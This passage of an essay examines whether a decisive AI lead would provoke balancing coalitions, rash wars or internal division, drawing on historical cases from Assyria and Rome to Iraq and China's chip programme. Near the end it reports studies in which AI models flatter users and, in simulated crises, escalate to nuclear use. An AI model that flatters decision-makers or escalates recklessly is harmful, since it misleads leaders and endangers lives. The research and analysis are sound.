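Wohlforth (2012) replied that the same period was the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, measured by wars, deaths or a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He called Monteiro's figures a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He added that long campaigns against insurgents caused well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars after 1990, and that a theory about relations between states does not easily explain such campaigns. The two findings are compatible, since a period can be peaceful for the world and violent for its strongest state. Monteiro's measure is more useful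 for judging how a lead affects the state that holds it.

By his definition, a superpower that could control how every other state behaved abroad would be a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply to it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense would be such a hegemon. Balancing is therefore a danger to a state that is still approaching that position, or to one that others wrongly believe has reached it.

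### Two tests of the theory

Waltz drew mainly on modern Europe, where Spain, France and Germany each met a coalition. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth and eight co-authors examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, the Greek city-states, Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States and the later East Asian order around China. The book-length version is *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). For each case, the researchers asked whether threatened states tried to balance and whether one state came to dominate anyway. Domination should have been rare if systems of states tended towards balance, but it was about as common as balance.

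Threatened states often tried to combine against a much stronger one. Assyria's neighbours joined forces to check its army at Qarqar in 853 BC, but Assyria later dominated the Middle East. In China, the rivals of the state of Qin formed several alliances, which Qin broke up with bribes and separate deals before it conquered the last rival in 221 BC. The studies attribute such failures partly to states that left the fighting to others or could not tell which neighbour was the real threat. A conqueror's success also depended heavily on whether it could govern the territory it took. Qin registered, taxed and conscripted its new subjects, so each conquest made the next one easier. AI might strengthen a conqueror's ability to govern by letting a few officials monitor a large population.

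Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, wrote in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, though perhaps not a weak one. The ancient cases are a limited guide because none of those states had nuclear weapons, which make conquest far more dangerous. Wohlforth was also not a neutral judge, because he had already argued that American dominance would last.

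Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, distinguished land power from sea power, which Waltz's theory treats alike. They compared alliances over the last five centuries in Europe, where armies mattered most, with those in the wider maritime system, where navies and trade did. They tested statistically whether great powers were more likely to ally against the leader as its share of power grew. Coalitions against a would-be master of the continent were frequent in Europe, but coalitions against the leading sea power were much less so, and they became fewer and smaller as power grew more concentrated. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

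Levy and Thompson explain this by what armies and navies can do. A large navy can ruin another great power's trade, but it cannot invade the country, occupy its territory or replace its government, as a large army can. Sea powers have also usually wanted markets more than European territory, and other states could profit from the trade they protected. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by the historian Sarah Paine, adds that the Industrial Revolution widened the difference between land and sea powers, because commerce began to build power much faster than war could.

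The cost of navies is another possible explanation for why states did not combine against sea powers. *Sea Power*, a study that uses data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of sea power to the high fixed cost of building a fleet. AI also has very high fixed costs, so if rivals failed to balance against sea powers because they could not afford to, even a threatening AI lead might not provoke balancing. If rivals held back because they felt safe, a threatening lead would provoke it.

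### Germany and Britain

States can react very differently to great strength, as the cases of Germany and Britain show. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in 1985 that states balance against threats, not against power alone. In his theory, a state seems more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and appears to have aggressive aims.

Germany defeated France in 1871, united under Prussia and annexed nearly all of Alsace and part of Lorraine. It now had the best army in Europe, in the middle of the continent, yet no coalition formed against it for twenty years. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, insisted that Germany wanted no more land in Europe. When German newspapers hinted at another war with France in 1875, Britain and Russia both told Germany to keep the peace, which warned Bismarck that a coalition might still form. He allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879 and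 Italy in 1882, and in 1887 he signed a secret treaty with Russia so that France would have no major ally.

Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890, and his new ministers let the Russian treaty lapse. France and Russia had formed an alliance by 1894. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet within easy reach of the British coast, and in 1905 and 1911 it challenged French control of Morocco. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. In August 1914 Germany was at war with all three.

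Geography alone cannot explain the change, because Germany was in the same place in 1880 as in 1910. But it had grown stronger. By 1913 it made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and even a chancellor as skilled as Bismarck might have struggled to reassure its neighbours. German policy probably determined how soon other states combined against it and how many joined. Britain had been closer to war with France and Russia than with Germany for most of the previous century, and it might have stayed out of their alliance if Germany had not built a fleet.

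Britain after 1815 had the world's strongest navy and, before long, its largest industrial economy. No coalition of great powers formed against it in the following century. Its army was too small to invade France or Russia alone, and water separated it from both. Britain had returned the East Indies to the Dutch and most of the captured French colonies to France. In the 1840s it opened its markets by abolishing its main tariffs on grain and its restrictions on foreign shipping. When Russia threatened the Ottoman Empire in 1853, France fought on Britain's side.

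British sea power still worried France, which launched an ironclad warship in 1859 to offset Britain's wooden fleet. Britain answered with a better one. Britain had faced a real coalition earlier, when France, Spain and the Dutch all fought it during the American War of Independence. Outside Europe, Britain used its sea power for conquest. It ruled most of India by the mid-nineteenth century and used its navy to force open Chinese ports in the war of 1839–42. Levy and Thompson's finding is about great powers, but sea power was much more dangerous to states that could not keep an army from landing.

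### HMS Dreadnought

Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and it was about three knots faster. It made every existing battleship look obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Critics at the time, including Sir William White, who had designed many of the older ships, complained that Britain had given up its lead and given Germany a chance to compete on equal terms.

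Suppose a leading state has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20. A new design makes them all worthless, so the leader loses its 20-ship advantage. But if its yards can build three new ships for every two the rival builds, it will have about 20 when the rival has 13. Britain and Germany had close to these numbers of dreadnought battleships at the start of the First World War.

The historian Arthur Marder defended the decision, arguing that Japan and the United States were already planning ships with similar armament, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway and Britain did better to move first. Germany did not begin its first comparable battleship until the middle of 1907, and it had to widen the Kiel Canal to let the larger ships through. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later questioned whether Germany was the main reason for the change. In their account, Admiral John Fisher,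 the head of the navy, wanted to save money and protect global trade, preferred fast battlecruisers to battleships, and was thinking about France and Russia too. Other historians, such as Matthew Seligmann, have since revived the view that Germany was central.

On balance, HMS Dreadnought did Britain little lasting harm, because shipyards and money mattered more than the old fleet. The arms race did more harm, because it used up money and made Germany seem more hostile.

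AI developers also make their own products obsolete. A rival several generations behind can skip the ones it missed if it can build the newest kind of model, and it learns from the leader's announcement that such a model is possible. But the leader keeps its chips and data centres, as Britain kept its shipyards. The *Sea Power* study also found that naval leadership moves in cycles, with periods of intense arms competition. An AI lead could follow the same pattern if a new method made the old infrastructure much less useful.

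### China's drive for its own chips

The clearest reaction to an AI lead so far has been over chips. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in some technologies America could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead and needed as large a lead as possible. The next month, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.

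China responded by trying to make the advanced chips it could no longer buy. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, which many experts had not expected so soon. In May 2024 Beijing set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The drive for independence continued even when Washington eased its controls. After it let the American company Nvidia resume sales of a weakened chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

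China's drive for its own chips also began long before the controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, covered ten industries, including aircraft and ships. In 2018 an American ban on sales to ZTE, a telecommunications company, nearly put it out of business. Chinese leaders would therefore have had good reasons to want their own chips even if American AI had been no better than theirs.

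The controls made China's effort to produce its own chips more urgent and brought its chipmakers more customers. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with familiar software, which left Chinese chipmakers with few buyers. The ban gave the AI companies a reason to accept worse chips, and their orders help pay for improvements. At the same time, the controls slow the whole effort by keeping the best manufacturing equipment out of China. Their net effect on the lead is disputed, but it is clearer that they strengthened China's motive to make its own chips.

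*Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2013) advises a sole superpower to defend the military status quo while accommodating the economic rise of others. Nuclear weapons already protect a major power from conquest, so it can safely stop arming at some point. But a rising power loses this reason to stop if the superpower tries to hold back its economic growth, as Stuenkel (2014) explains in a review of the book. Export controls on AI chips could easily look like such an attempt, because AI matters to the whole economy. The same chip can train a weapons system or a medical model, though American officials describe the controls as narrow and aimed at military uses.

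A decisive AI lead would weaken the other half of Monteiro's argument. If China came to doubt that its nuclear forces could survive, it would no longer be safe enough to stop arming, however generous American trade policy became.

China made its early chip plans because it depended on a rival. The controls explain much of the speed of its chip effort since 2022, and the United States imposed them largely to preserve its lead. In that sense the lead did provoke balancing, but through a policy that a different American government might not have chosen.

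### Allies and middle powers

America's allies have reacted differently. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That September the Dutch company ASML, which makes the world's most advanced chip-making machines, put €1.3 billion into Mistral, a French AI developer. South Korea chose five teams that year to build national models. Other countries moved closer to the leader. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed in 2025 to host a huge data centre for OpenAI.

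Little of this is balancing in the strict sense, because none of these governments is arming against the United States or forming a military alliance to check it. Most of the new computing centres will run on American chips, so they reduce dependence on American models and cloud companies but increase dependence on Nvidia. Segal doubts that middle powers can realistically become fully independent, and warns that they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Brooks and Wohlforth thought that a gap of this kind would make opposition pointless.

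Much of the European effort is a response to American policy. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the report alarmed European officials who used the same products. President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners in April 2025, and in January 2026 he threatened European countries with further tariffs over Greenland. That month the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, including on AI.

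If other states are responding to the American AI lead, their efforts should concentrate on AI and grow when American models improve. If they are responding to trade policy, their efforts should extend to other goods and grow with tariffs, and if they are responding to one government, their efforts should fade when it leaves office. Europe's plans extend to payment systems, satellites and weapons, and they accelerated after the disputes of 2025, which suggests that Europe is responding mainly to trade policy and distrust of the Trump administration. But European governments had started a joint project to reduce their dependence on American cloud companies by 2020, before ChatGPT or Trump's second term, so some of the worry will probably outlast his presidency.

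The AI lead still makes such quarrels more serious. A steel tariff raises prices, but a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American models could lose much more if Washington cut off access. Segal points out that a company could also withhold its models or computing power from a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content rules. As AI spreads through the economy, each dispute with the United States gives its allies a stronger reason to find another supplier.

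### Is an AI lead more like an army or a navy?

For most countries, the American lead has so far resembled sea power. It is expensive to build, private companies earn money by selling access to it, and customers abroad benefit. The United States is also far from most countries that buy its AI, and many of them want American protection from China or Russia. Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests that states in this position are more likely to join the leader than to combine against it.

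The comparison is imperfect because distance protects a country much less from AI than from an army. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) object that scholars too often treat all military capabilities as interchangeable. This is a mistake with AI, because the same lead might produce better translation software, swarms of drones or a way into another state's nuclear command system. Levy and Thompson quote Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because militarism encroached on social and political freedom. An AI that could monitor a foreign population or disable its government would encroach on that freedom without soldiers crossing the border.

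AI developers encourage this fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a claim by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that Chinese projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard doubts that a better model would be enough by itself, but Chinese leaders may well draw the same conclusion as Amodei about an American lead.

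An AI lead therefore looks like sea power to states that buy from the leader and trust it, but more like land power to a rival that fears for its survival. It would look more like land power to every state as the leader came closer to being able to disarm a nuclear state or control governments from a distance. The leader's allies might then fear it more than they feared its rivals, and states could begin to form the kind of coalition that they did not form against Britain.

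Other states might not have time to form a coalition against the leader. France and Russia took more than twenty years after 1871 to ally against Germany, and Britain took over a decade more to settle with both. An AI lead could grow from worrying to decisive much faster, so states would rely on the alliances they already had. But partners could share a finished model in hours, though they could not share chips so easily.

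These differences favour the United States over China as the holder. China has land borders with 14 countries, disputes with several neighbours and a very large army close to all of them. A Chinese lead would add to a threat those neighbours already take seriously, and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines are already American allies. China could reduce the danger by giving its models away and settling some of its disputes, much as Bismarck worked to convince Europe that Germany wanted no more land. The United States starts with more trust, but it could lose that trust by using its allies' dependence against them.

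## Does a great advantage lead its holder into rash wars?

A leading state that faces no hostile coalition can still hurt itself by starting rash wars, meaning wars its leaders would have avoided if they had fairly estimated the losses. Monteiro's count of American wars after 1991 shows that a sole superpower may fight often, but frequent wars are not necessarily rash.

### Why superiority might mislead a government

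Leaders may be too sure of winning. Dominic Johnson points out in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that opponents rarely go to war unless each thinks it can win, so one of them must be wrong. He blames "positive illusions", the common human tendency to exaggerate one's own virtue, control over events and prospects. In a later experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2006), people played the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute. Most expected to do better than average, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack without provocation.

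The weaker side can have these illusions too, and they may help it. *Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein, 2021) reviews a later book in which Johnson credits George Washington's overconfidence with keeping a nearly hopeless rebellion alive. The British were also overconfident, but this led them to dismiss the Americans and fail to press on when they could have destroyed Washington's army.

Groups inside a country may also push it into wars that benefit them and harm everyone else. Jack Snyder examined Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States in *Myths of Empire* (1991). *Snyder*, a set of notes on the book at adambrown.info, explains that society as a whole pays for over-expansion while a few can collect the gains. Snyder argues that these few get their way by logrolling, in which groups support one another's projects. Suppose three groups each want a project that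 costs the country 30 and earns that group 10. If each group pays a tenth of all costs, it pays 9 for the three projects and gains 10, so it supports the whole package even though the country spends 90 to gain 30. The coalition then spreads reassuring myths, such as that conquest is easy or that enemies will back down, and its own members may come to believe them. In Germany before 1914, industrialists got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs, which angered Russia.

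A government may also expand its aims because force seems to cost little, even if nobody is deluded or corrupt. Suppose a government has ten disputes, which it values at 1, 2, and so on up to 10. If a war costs 8 on the same scale, only two disputes are worth fighting over. If better weapons reduce the cost to 3, seven are. But if one war in five turns into an occupation and costs 50 instead, the average cost is 12.4, and no dispute is worth a war. Superiority is therefore most misleading when it reduces the cost of the opening battles but not the later costs.

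The United States enlarged its aims in this way in Korea. It entered the war in June 1950 to save South Korea. After a successful landing at Inchon that September, it decided to conquer the North as well, and China intervened.

### Israel, 1967 to 1973

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Within six days Israel had taken the Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. Fewer than 1,000 Israeli soldiers died.

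Egypt's next president, Anwar Sadat, told a United Nations envoy in February 1971 that he would sign a peace agreement if Israel left Egyptian territory and met some other terms. Israel replied that it would not return to its 1967 borders. Its leaders thought the captured land made the country safer, and they saw little risk in waiting because they did not believe Egypt could take it back.

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers or missiles that could hit Israel's airfields and cities, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This theory, which became known as "the Concept", was based on good sources, including a Mossad informant close to the Egyptian leadership, and was probably accurate for a time.

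Late in 1972 Sadat decided to fight without those weapons. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip about 10 kilometres deep, within range of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. Israel's air superiority would matter much less there. Egyptian infantry would carry guided missiles to stop Israeli tanks, and engineers would use high-pressure water pumps to cut through the sand rampart on the Israeli bank. Sadat needed only to show that Israel could not keep Sinai in peace, which he could do without defeating Israel.

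Israeli analysts saw much of the preparation, but Egypt had held so many exercises that another one looked normal. When Israel partly mobilised its reserves in May 1973, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and he seemed to have been right. In late September King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was ready for war. Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria in the first days of October, but Zeira still considered an attack improbable. The Mossad informant gave a definite warning only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

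About 450 Israeli soldiers were in the forts along the canal. Roughly 100,000 Egyptians crossed in the first day or so, and Israel's first large counterattack failed. Israel recovered once its reserves arrived and Egyptian tanks moved beyond the cover of their missiles. By the ceasefire it had surrounded an Egyptian army and come within artillery range of Damascus. But about 2,600 Israelis had died, and Meir resigned the following April. Egypt regained all of Sinai under a peace treaty signed in 1979.

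Israel's superiority led it into a false sense of security rather than a rash attack, since it did not start this war. Its analysts were right that Egypt would lose a full-scale war, but they wrongly inferred that Egypt would not begin a smaller one. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) gives Egypt's plan as an example of a "limited aims" strategy, which weak states often use when they attack strong ones. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, but they were a poor deterrent against an army that meant to stop in the Sinai desert.

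Israel made a similar mistake fifty years later. Officials believed they had deterred Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, and relied on a border fence with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to disable some of this equipment, broke through the fence and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the plan more than a year earlier but judged it beyond Hamas's abilities.

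### The United States in Iraq

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 with about 160,000 troops, some 130,000 of them American. An older American plan had called for about 400,000. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, wanted a smaller force because he believed that precision weapons and better information could make up for having fewer troops. He was right about the invasion itself. American troops took Baghdad on 9 April, and about 140 Americans had died by the time President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May.

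The administration had expected the occupation to be easier than the invasion. In February General Eric Shinseki, the head of the army, had told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called this "wildly off the mark" and said it was hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. Early plans would have cut the American force to about 30,000 by the autumn.

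A common planning figure, drawn from earlier British campaigns, is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq's 25 million people would have required 500,000 by this measure, but the invasion force supplied only about six per 1,000. The figure is a rough guide, but there were too few troops to stop looters from stripping ministries or to guard many of the weapons depots. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work.

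By the summer insurgents were attacking the Americans with roadside bombs, and in 2006 the fighting became a civil war between Sunni and Shia Muslims. The United States raised its force to about 170,000 in 2007 and allied with Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda. Violence fell sharply, and the United States completed its withdrawal in December 2011. By then nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died. Before the war, the White House budget director had suggested that it might cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but Congress had provided about $800 billion by 2011.

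The war did remove Saddam Hussein, and Iraq has held competitive elections since 2005. But Iraq did not have the banned weapons that the United States had gone to war over, and parties close to Iran became powerful in Baghdad. In 2014 the Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency, seized Mosul, and American forces returned. The US Army's own history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that Iran appeared to be the only victor.

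### How often do stronger states lose?

Arreguín-Toft's statistics suggest that Iraq was not a freak result. He measured a side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included wars between 1800 and 1998 in which the stronger side had at least a five-to-one advantage after this adjustment. Weak sides won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and their share of victories rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950.

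Arreguín-Toft explains the results by whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or terror against civilians, aims to destroy its will to fight. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its strength, and it won 76 per cent of such wars. If the approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid that strength, and it won 63 per cent. Those wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. He thinks delay especially harms strong states because they expect a quick victory, and their leaders must escalate or look incompetent when it does not come.

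But his theory explains only a small part of the historical trend. The share of wars in which the two sides took different approaches rose from 5.9 per cent before 1850 to 22.2 per cent after 1950. At his own success rates, that change would have raised the weak sides' share of victories by about six percentage points, but their share actually rose by about 43. He also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong. Records of many colonial wars lack troop numbers or strategies.

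His measure of strength also makes his results hard to apply to AI. He multiplies a state's population by its number of soldiers, so a state with just over three times as many of each counts as overwhelmingly strong. The measure leaves out technology and wealth, so his results provide little direct evidence about a state whose advantage comes from AI.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 guerrilla insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterwards, counting draws as losses. Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to tanks, trucks and aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the local population, often by force, and so learned who held power in each village and who might change sides. A mechanised army brings its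 supplies from home, so it learns much less about the people around it. When it cannot tell insurgents from their neighbours, it punishes the wrong people and creates new enemies.

To test this, they compared armies after 1918 by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Holding other factors constant, the expected chance of victory was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter. Foreign occupiers and states whose enemies had outside help also did worse. A country's general power was associated with victory before 1918 but not afterwards.

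The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 89 per cent around the 50 per cent figure. For the period after 1945, one interval extends to a fall of 116 per cent, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one heavily mechanised and one lightly. But the heavy division had its headquarters in Tikrit, in Saddam Hussein's home region, so it would probably have met more hostility whatever its equipment.

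Other scholars doubt that machines are the main cause. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on how armies are structured or how strong the insurgents are, and looks for the origins of failure in colonial rule. Van Wie and Jacob Walden used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to compare how different forces performed in the same war. They concluded that equipment should be considered together with how commanders use it. An officer with armoured vehicles can still order soldiers to get out and talk to people.

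AI could reduce the ignorance that Lyall and Wilson describe. Software can translate intercepted calls, recognise faces and track who meets whom, which would help an occupier find insurgents. But an army of drones would have even fewer soldiers talking to local people. The occupier might know where everyone in a town was without knowing whom they trusted or why they had started to hide weapons. Automated surveillance may also give people a new reason to resist. A state that led in AI could therefore find conquest much easier but governing the conquered still hard, a combination that makes force look more effective than it is.

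### Did superiority cause these wars?

Egypt would have wanted Sinai back however strong Israel was. But Israeli analysts based the Concept on Israel's air superiority, so the advantage contributed to the surprise. Its effect on diplomacy is less clear. A weaker Israel might have accepted Sadat's terms in 1971, or it might have thought it needed Sinai even more as a buffer.

In Iraq, military superiority made the war possible but was not enough to cause it. The United States would hardly have tried to overthrow a government 10,000 kilometres away with 160,000 troops if it had expected a hard fight. But the Bush administration also acted out of fear. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made its leaders much less willing to tolerate Saddam Hussein, and they sincerely believed he had some banned weapons. The expected difficulty of a war helped determine where they acted on that fear. North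 Korea was further along in its nuclear programme, but Washington did not invade it, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul.

Overconfidence explains the poor planning for the occupation of Iraq better than it explains the decision to invade. The evidence for Snyder's mechanism is weaker. Defence contractors profited from the war and Iraqi exiles lobbied for it, but neither group seems to have been powerful enough to bring it about.

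In 1991, with a similar advantage over the same enemy, the United States led a coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait after weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting. The road to Baghdad was largely open, but President George H. W. Bush halted the advance. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that going further would have broken up the coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country. Stopping left Saddam Hussein in power, and he crushed two uprisings that spring and remained a problem for twelve years. But the decision shows that a dominant state can foresee the burdens of occupation and avoid them.

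Wars like the one in 2003 are much more famous than decisions like the one in 1991, and this distorts arguments about hubris. Suppose 40 states gain a great advantage and 10 of them go on to fight a disastrous war. A historian who studies only those 10 will find that an advantage preceded every disaster. To learn whether the advantage mattered, the historian would also need to study the 30 states that avoided disaster and a group of states that never had an advantage. If a quarter of that last group also fought disastrous wars, the advantage made no difference. Rashness does not require a lead, since Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a far smaller economy.

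Johnson's cases are better chosen than most because they include crises that did not lead to war. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Overconfidence and War*, he compared the First World War and Vietnam with the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis. But four cases are too few to show how often confidence leads to war. The large datasets are not limited to famous disasters, but they include only wars that happened, so they leave out every occasion when a strong state got its way without fighting or decided that a war was not worth it.

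The evidence suggests that a large advantage gives leaders more opportunities for war and makes it easier for them to ignore what happens after the first victory. Whether they go to war still depends on their motives and on whether anyone around them can make them consider the later consequences.

### Would AI advice make leaders more careful?

A state with a large AI lead would probably use its AI to advise on war. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, calls AGI a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. An AI adviser could describe the enemy's best response to a plan or estimate how many soldiers an occupation would need. Unlike an officer, it would not risk losing a promotion by contradicting a minister.

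But in both 1973 and 2003 the main problem was how people used the information they had. Israel had seen the Egyptian troops, and an AI that relied on the Concept would have classed them as another exercise. In January 2003 American intelligence agencies warned that Iraqi groups might fight one another after an invasion, but the warning had little effect on the plans. An essay in War on the Rocks cites Norman Dixon, a psychologist who studied military failures and listed ignored intelligence reports, overconfidence and underestimating the enemy among their common causes. Leaders who disregard human analysts can also disregard an AI, or keep rephrasing the question until it produces the answer they want.

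Current AI models may make this easier because they tend to agree with their users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better. The experiments involved ordinary people's private quarrels, and a defence ministry could train its models to challenge users. But it may face pressure to keep them agreeable if ministers also prefer advice that agrees with them.

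In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. The models reasoned at length about deception and their opponents' intentions, so simple incompetence does not explain the result. They may have escalated because they treated the crises as games in which nobody dies, and because no human leader was there to overrule them. The experiment is a good reason not to let such models make such decisions themselves, but it is weak evidence about what happens when they advise a human leader.

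Neither experiment gave AI advice to officials who believed their country was far ahead. Such officials might trust the advice too much, because the AI predicting an easy victory would be the same AI whose power had already led them to expect one. They could check its forecasts of elections or harvests against thousands of results, but there have been few wars, and none fought with the new weapons. They might therefore treat an estimated 90 per cent chance of success as reliable when it was mostly a guess.

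The danger would be greatest where subordinates are afraid to disagree. President Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers, and Russia expected to take Kyiv within days. Power in China has also become more concentrated under Xi Jinping, and its army has not fought a major war since 1979, so a Chinese government with an AI lead would have little recent experience against which to check an optimistic forecast. The United States has fought more recently and has more people who are free to object in public, but Shinseki's warning to the Senate in 2003 did not change the plan for Iraq.

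## Does a state grow less united once it has no serious rival?

A decisive lead could also harm its holder by removing the enemy that had united its people. Writers have made this argument about powerful states since ancient times, usually citing Rome.

### Rome after Carthage

Rome fought three wars against Carthage, a North African trading power, between 264 and 146 BC. In the second, Hannibal invaded Italy and nearly destroyed the republic. Carthage never recovered from losing that war, but the Roman senator Cato the Elder kept demanding its destruction. According to Plutarch, who wrote some 250 years later, the senator Scipio Nasica answered that Rome should spare the city because fear of it disciplined the Roman people. Cato won the argument, and a Roman army razed Carthage in 146 BC.

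Thirteen years later the tribune Tiberius Gracchus pushed through a law to share out public land, and a group of senators and their followers, led by Nasica's son, clubbed him and about 300 of his supporters to death. Gracchus's brother Gaius died in similar violence in 121 BC. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched his army on Rome, and Julius Caesar's invasion of Italy in 49 BC began the wars that ended the republic.

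In *The War with Jugurtha*, written about 40 BC, Sallust blamed Rome's divisions on the destruction of Carthage. He thought that "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state" while Carthage stood, and that afterwards the nobles abused their position and the people abused their liberty. *Sallust, Jugurtha, and the Metus Hostilis* (*metus hostilis* means "fear of an enemy") interprets him as saying that the Romans lost their sense of who they were once they had no enemy worth fearing.

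But the same chapter of Sallust also describes material grievances. A few men controlled the treasury and the provinces, generals shared the spoils with their friends, and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' families off their land while the soldiers were away.

Modern historians have mostly developed these other explanations. Keith Hopkins argued in 1978 that long wars overseas took farmers from their fields while the rich used the profits of conquest to buy land and slaves to work it. Nathan Rosenstein replied in 2004 that most soldiers were young unmarried men whose families could manage without them, and that families had divided their farms into smaller and smaller plots as the population grew. P. A. Brunt stressed that Rome increasingly recruited men who owned little or nothing and who depended on their generals to get them land when they left the army. This helps explain why Sulla's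 soldiers followed him against their own city.

The timing also fits Sallust's account poorly. In 151 BC, while Carthage still stood, Roman tribunes jailed both consuls in a quarrel over conscription. Nor did a new enemy bring lasting unity. Germanic tribes destroyed a large Roman army in 105 BC, and frightened voters elected the general Marius consul five years running. He had beaten the tribes by 101 BC, and the next year a mob killed another reforming tribune. Fear may have delayed some of Rome's quarrels, but conquest had given the Romans more to fight over and armies to fight with.

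### Desch's theory

Michael Desch argued in *War and Strong States, Peace and Weak States?* (1996) that intense competition between states had increased both their cohesion and the range of things their governments did. He thought the end of the Cold War might bring a "threat trough", in which some states would break up and many would stop growing.

A rival could unite a state in two ways. The first is psychological. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Does America Need an Enemy?* (2016) explains, people quickly sort themselves into "us" and "them", and a foreign "them" can make fellow citizens seem more alike. The second is that people may calculate that quarrelling among themselves is riskier when they face an enemy.

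Suppose a faction has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 by fighting, and would lose 3 in the fight whether or not it won. It expects to gain 2, so it will reject any settlement that offers less. If a foreign rival would exploit the fight and make the faction lose another 4, the faction expects to lose 2 and will accept almost any settlement. Once the rival is gone, the faction will still accept a settlement that gives it 4, but will fight rather than accept one that gives it only 1. The loss of a rival is therefore most dangerous where one group has been tolerating a bad settlement.

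Desch likewise expected the worst trouble in states with deep ethnic or social divisions, such as Syria, Afghanistan and South Africa. In his later work on armed forces, he argued that civilians control the army best when the country faces a serious threat from abroad and little threat at home, and worst when the reverse is true. If both threats are high, or both low, his theory yields no firm prediction, and the outcome may depend on the army's own doctrine. In *Soldiers, States, and Structures* (1998), he applied this theory to the United States and found that civilian control had weakened since the Cold War, though not to the point of crisis.

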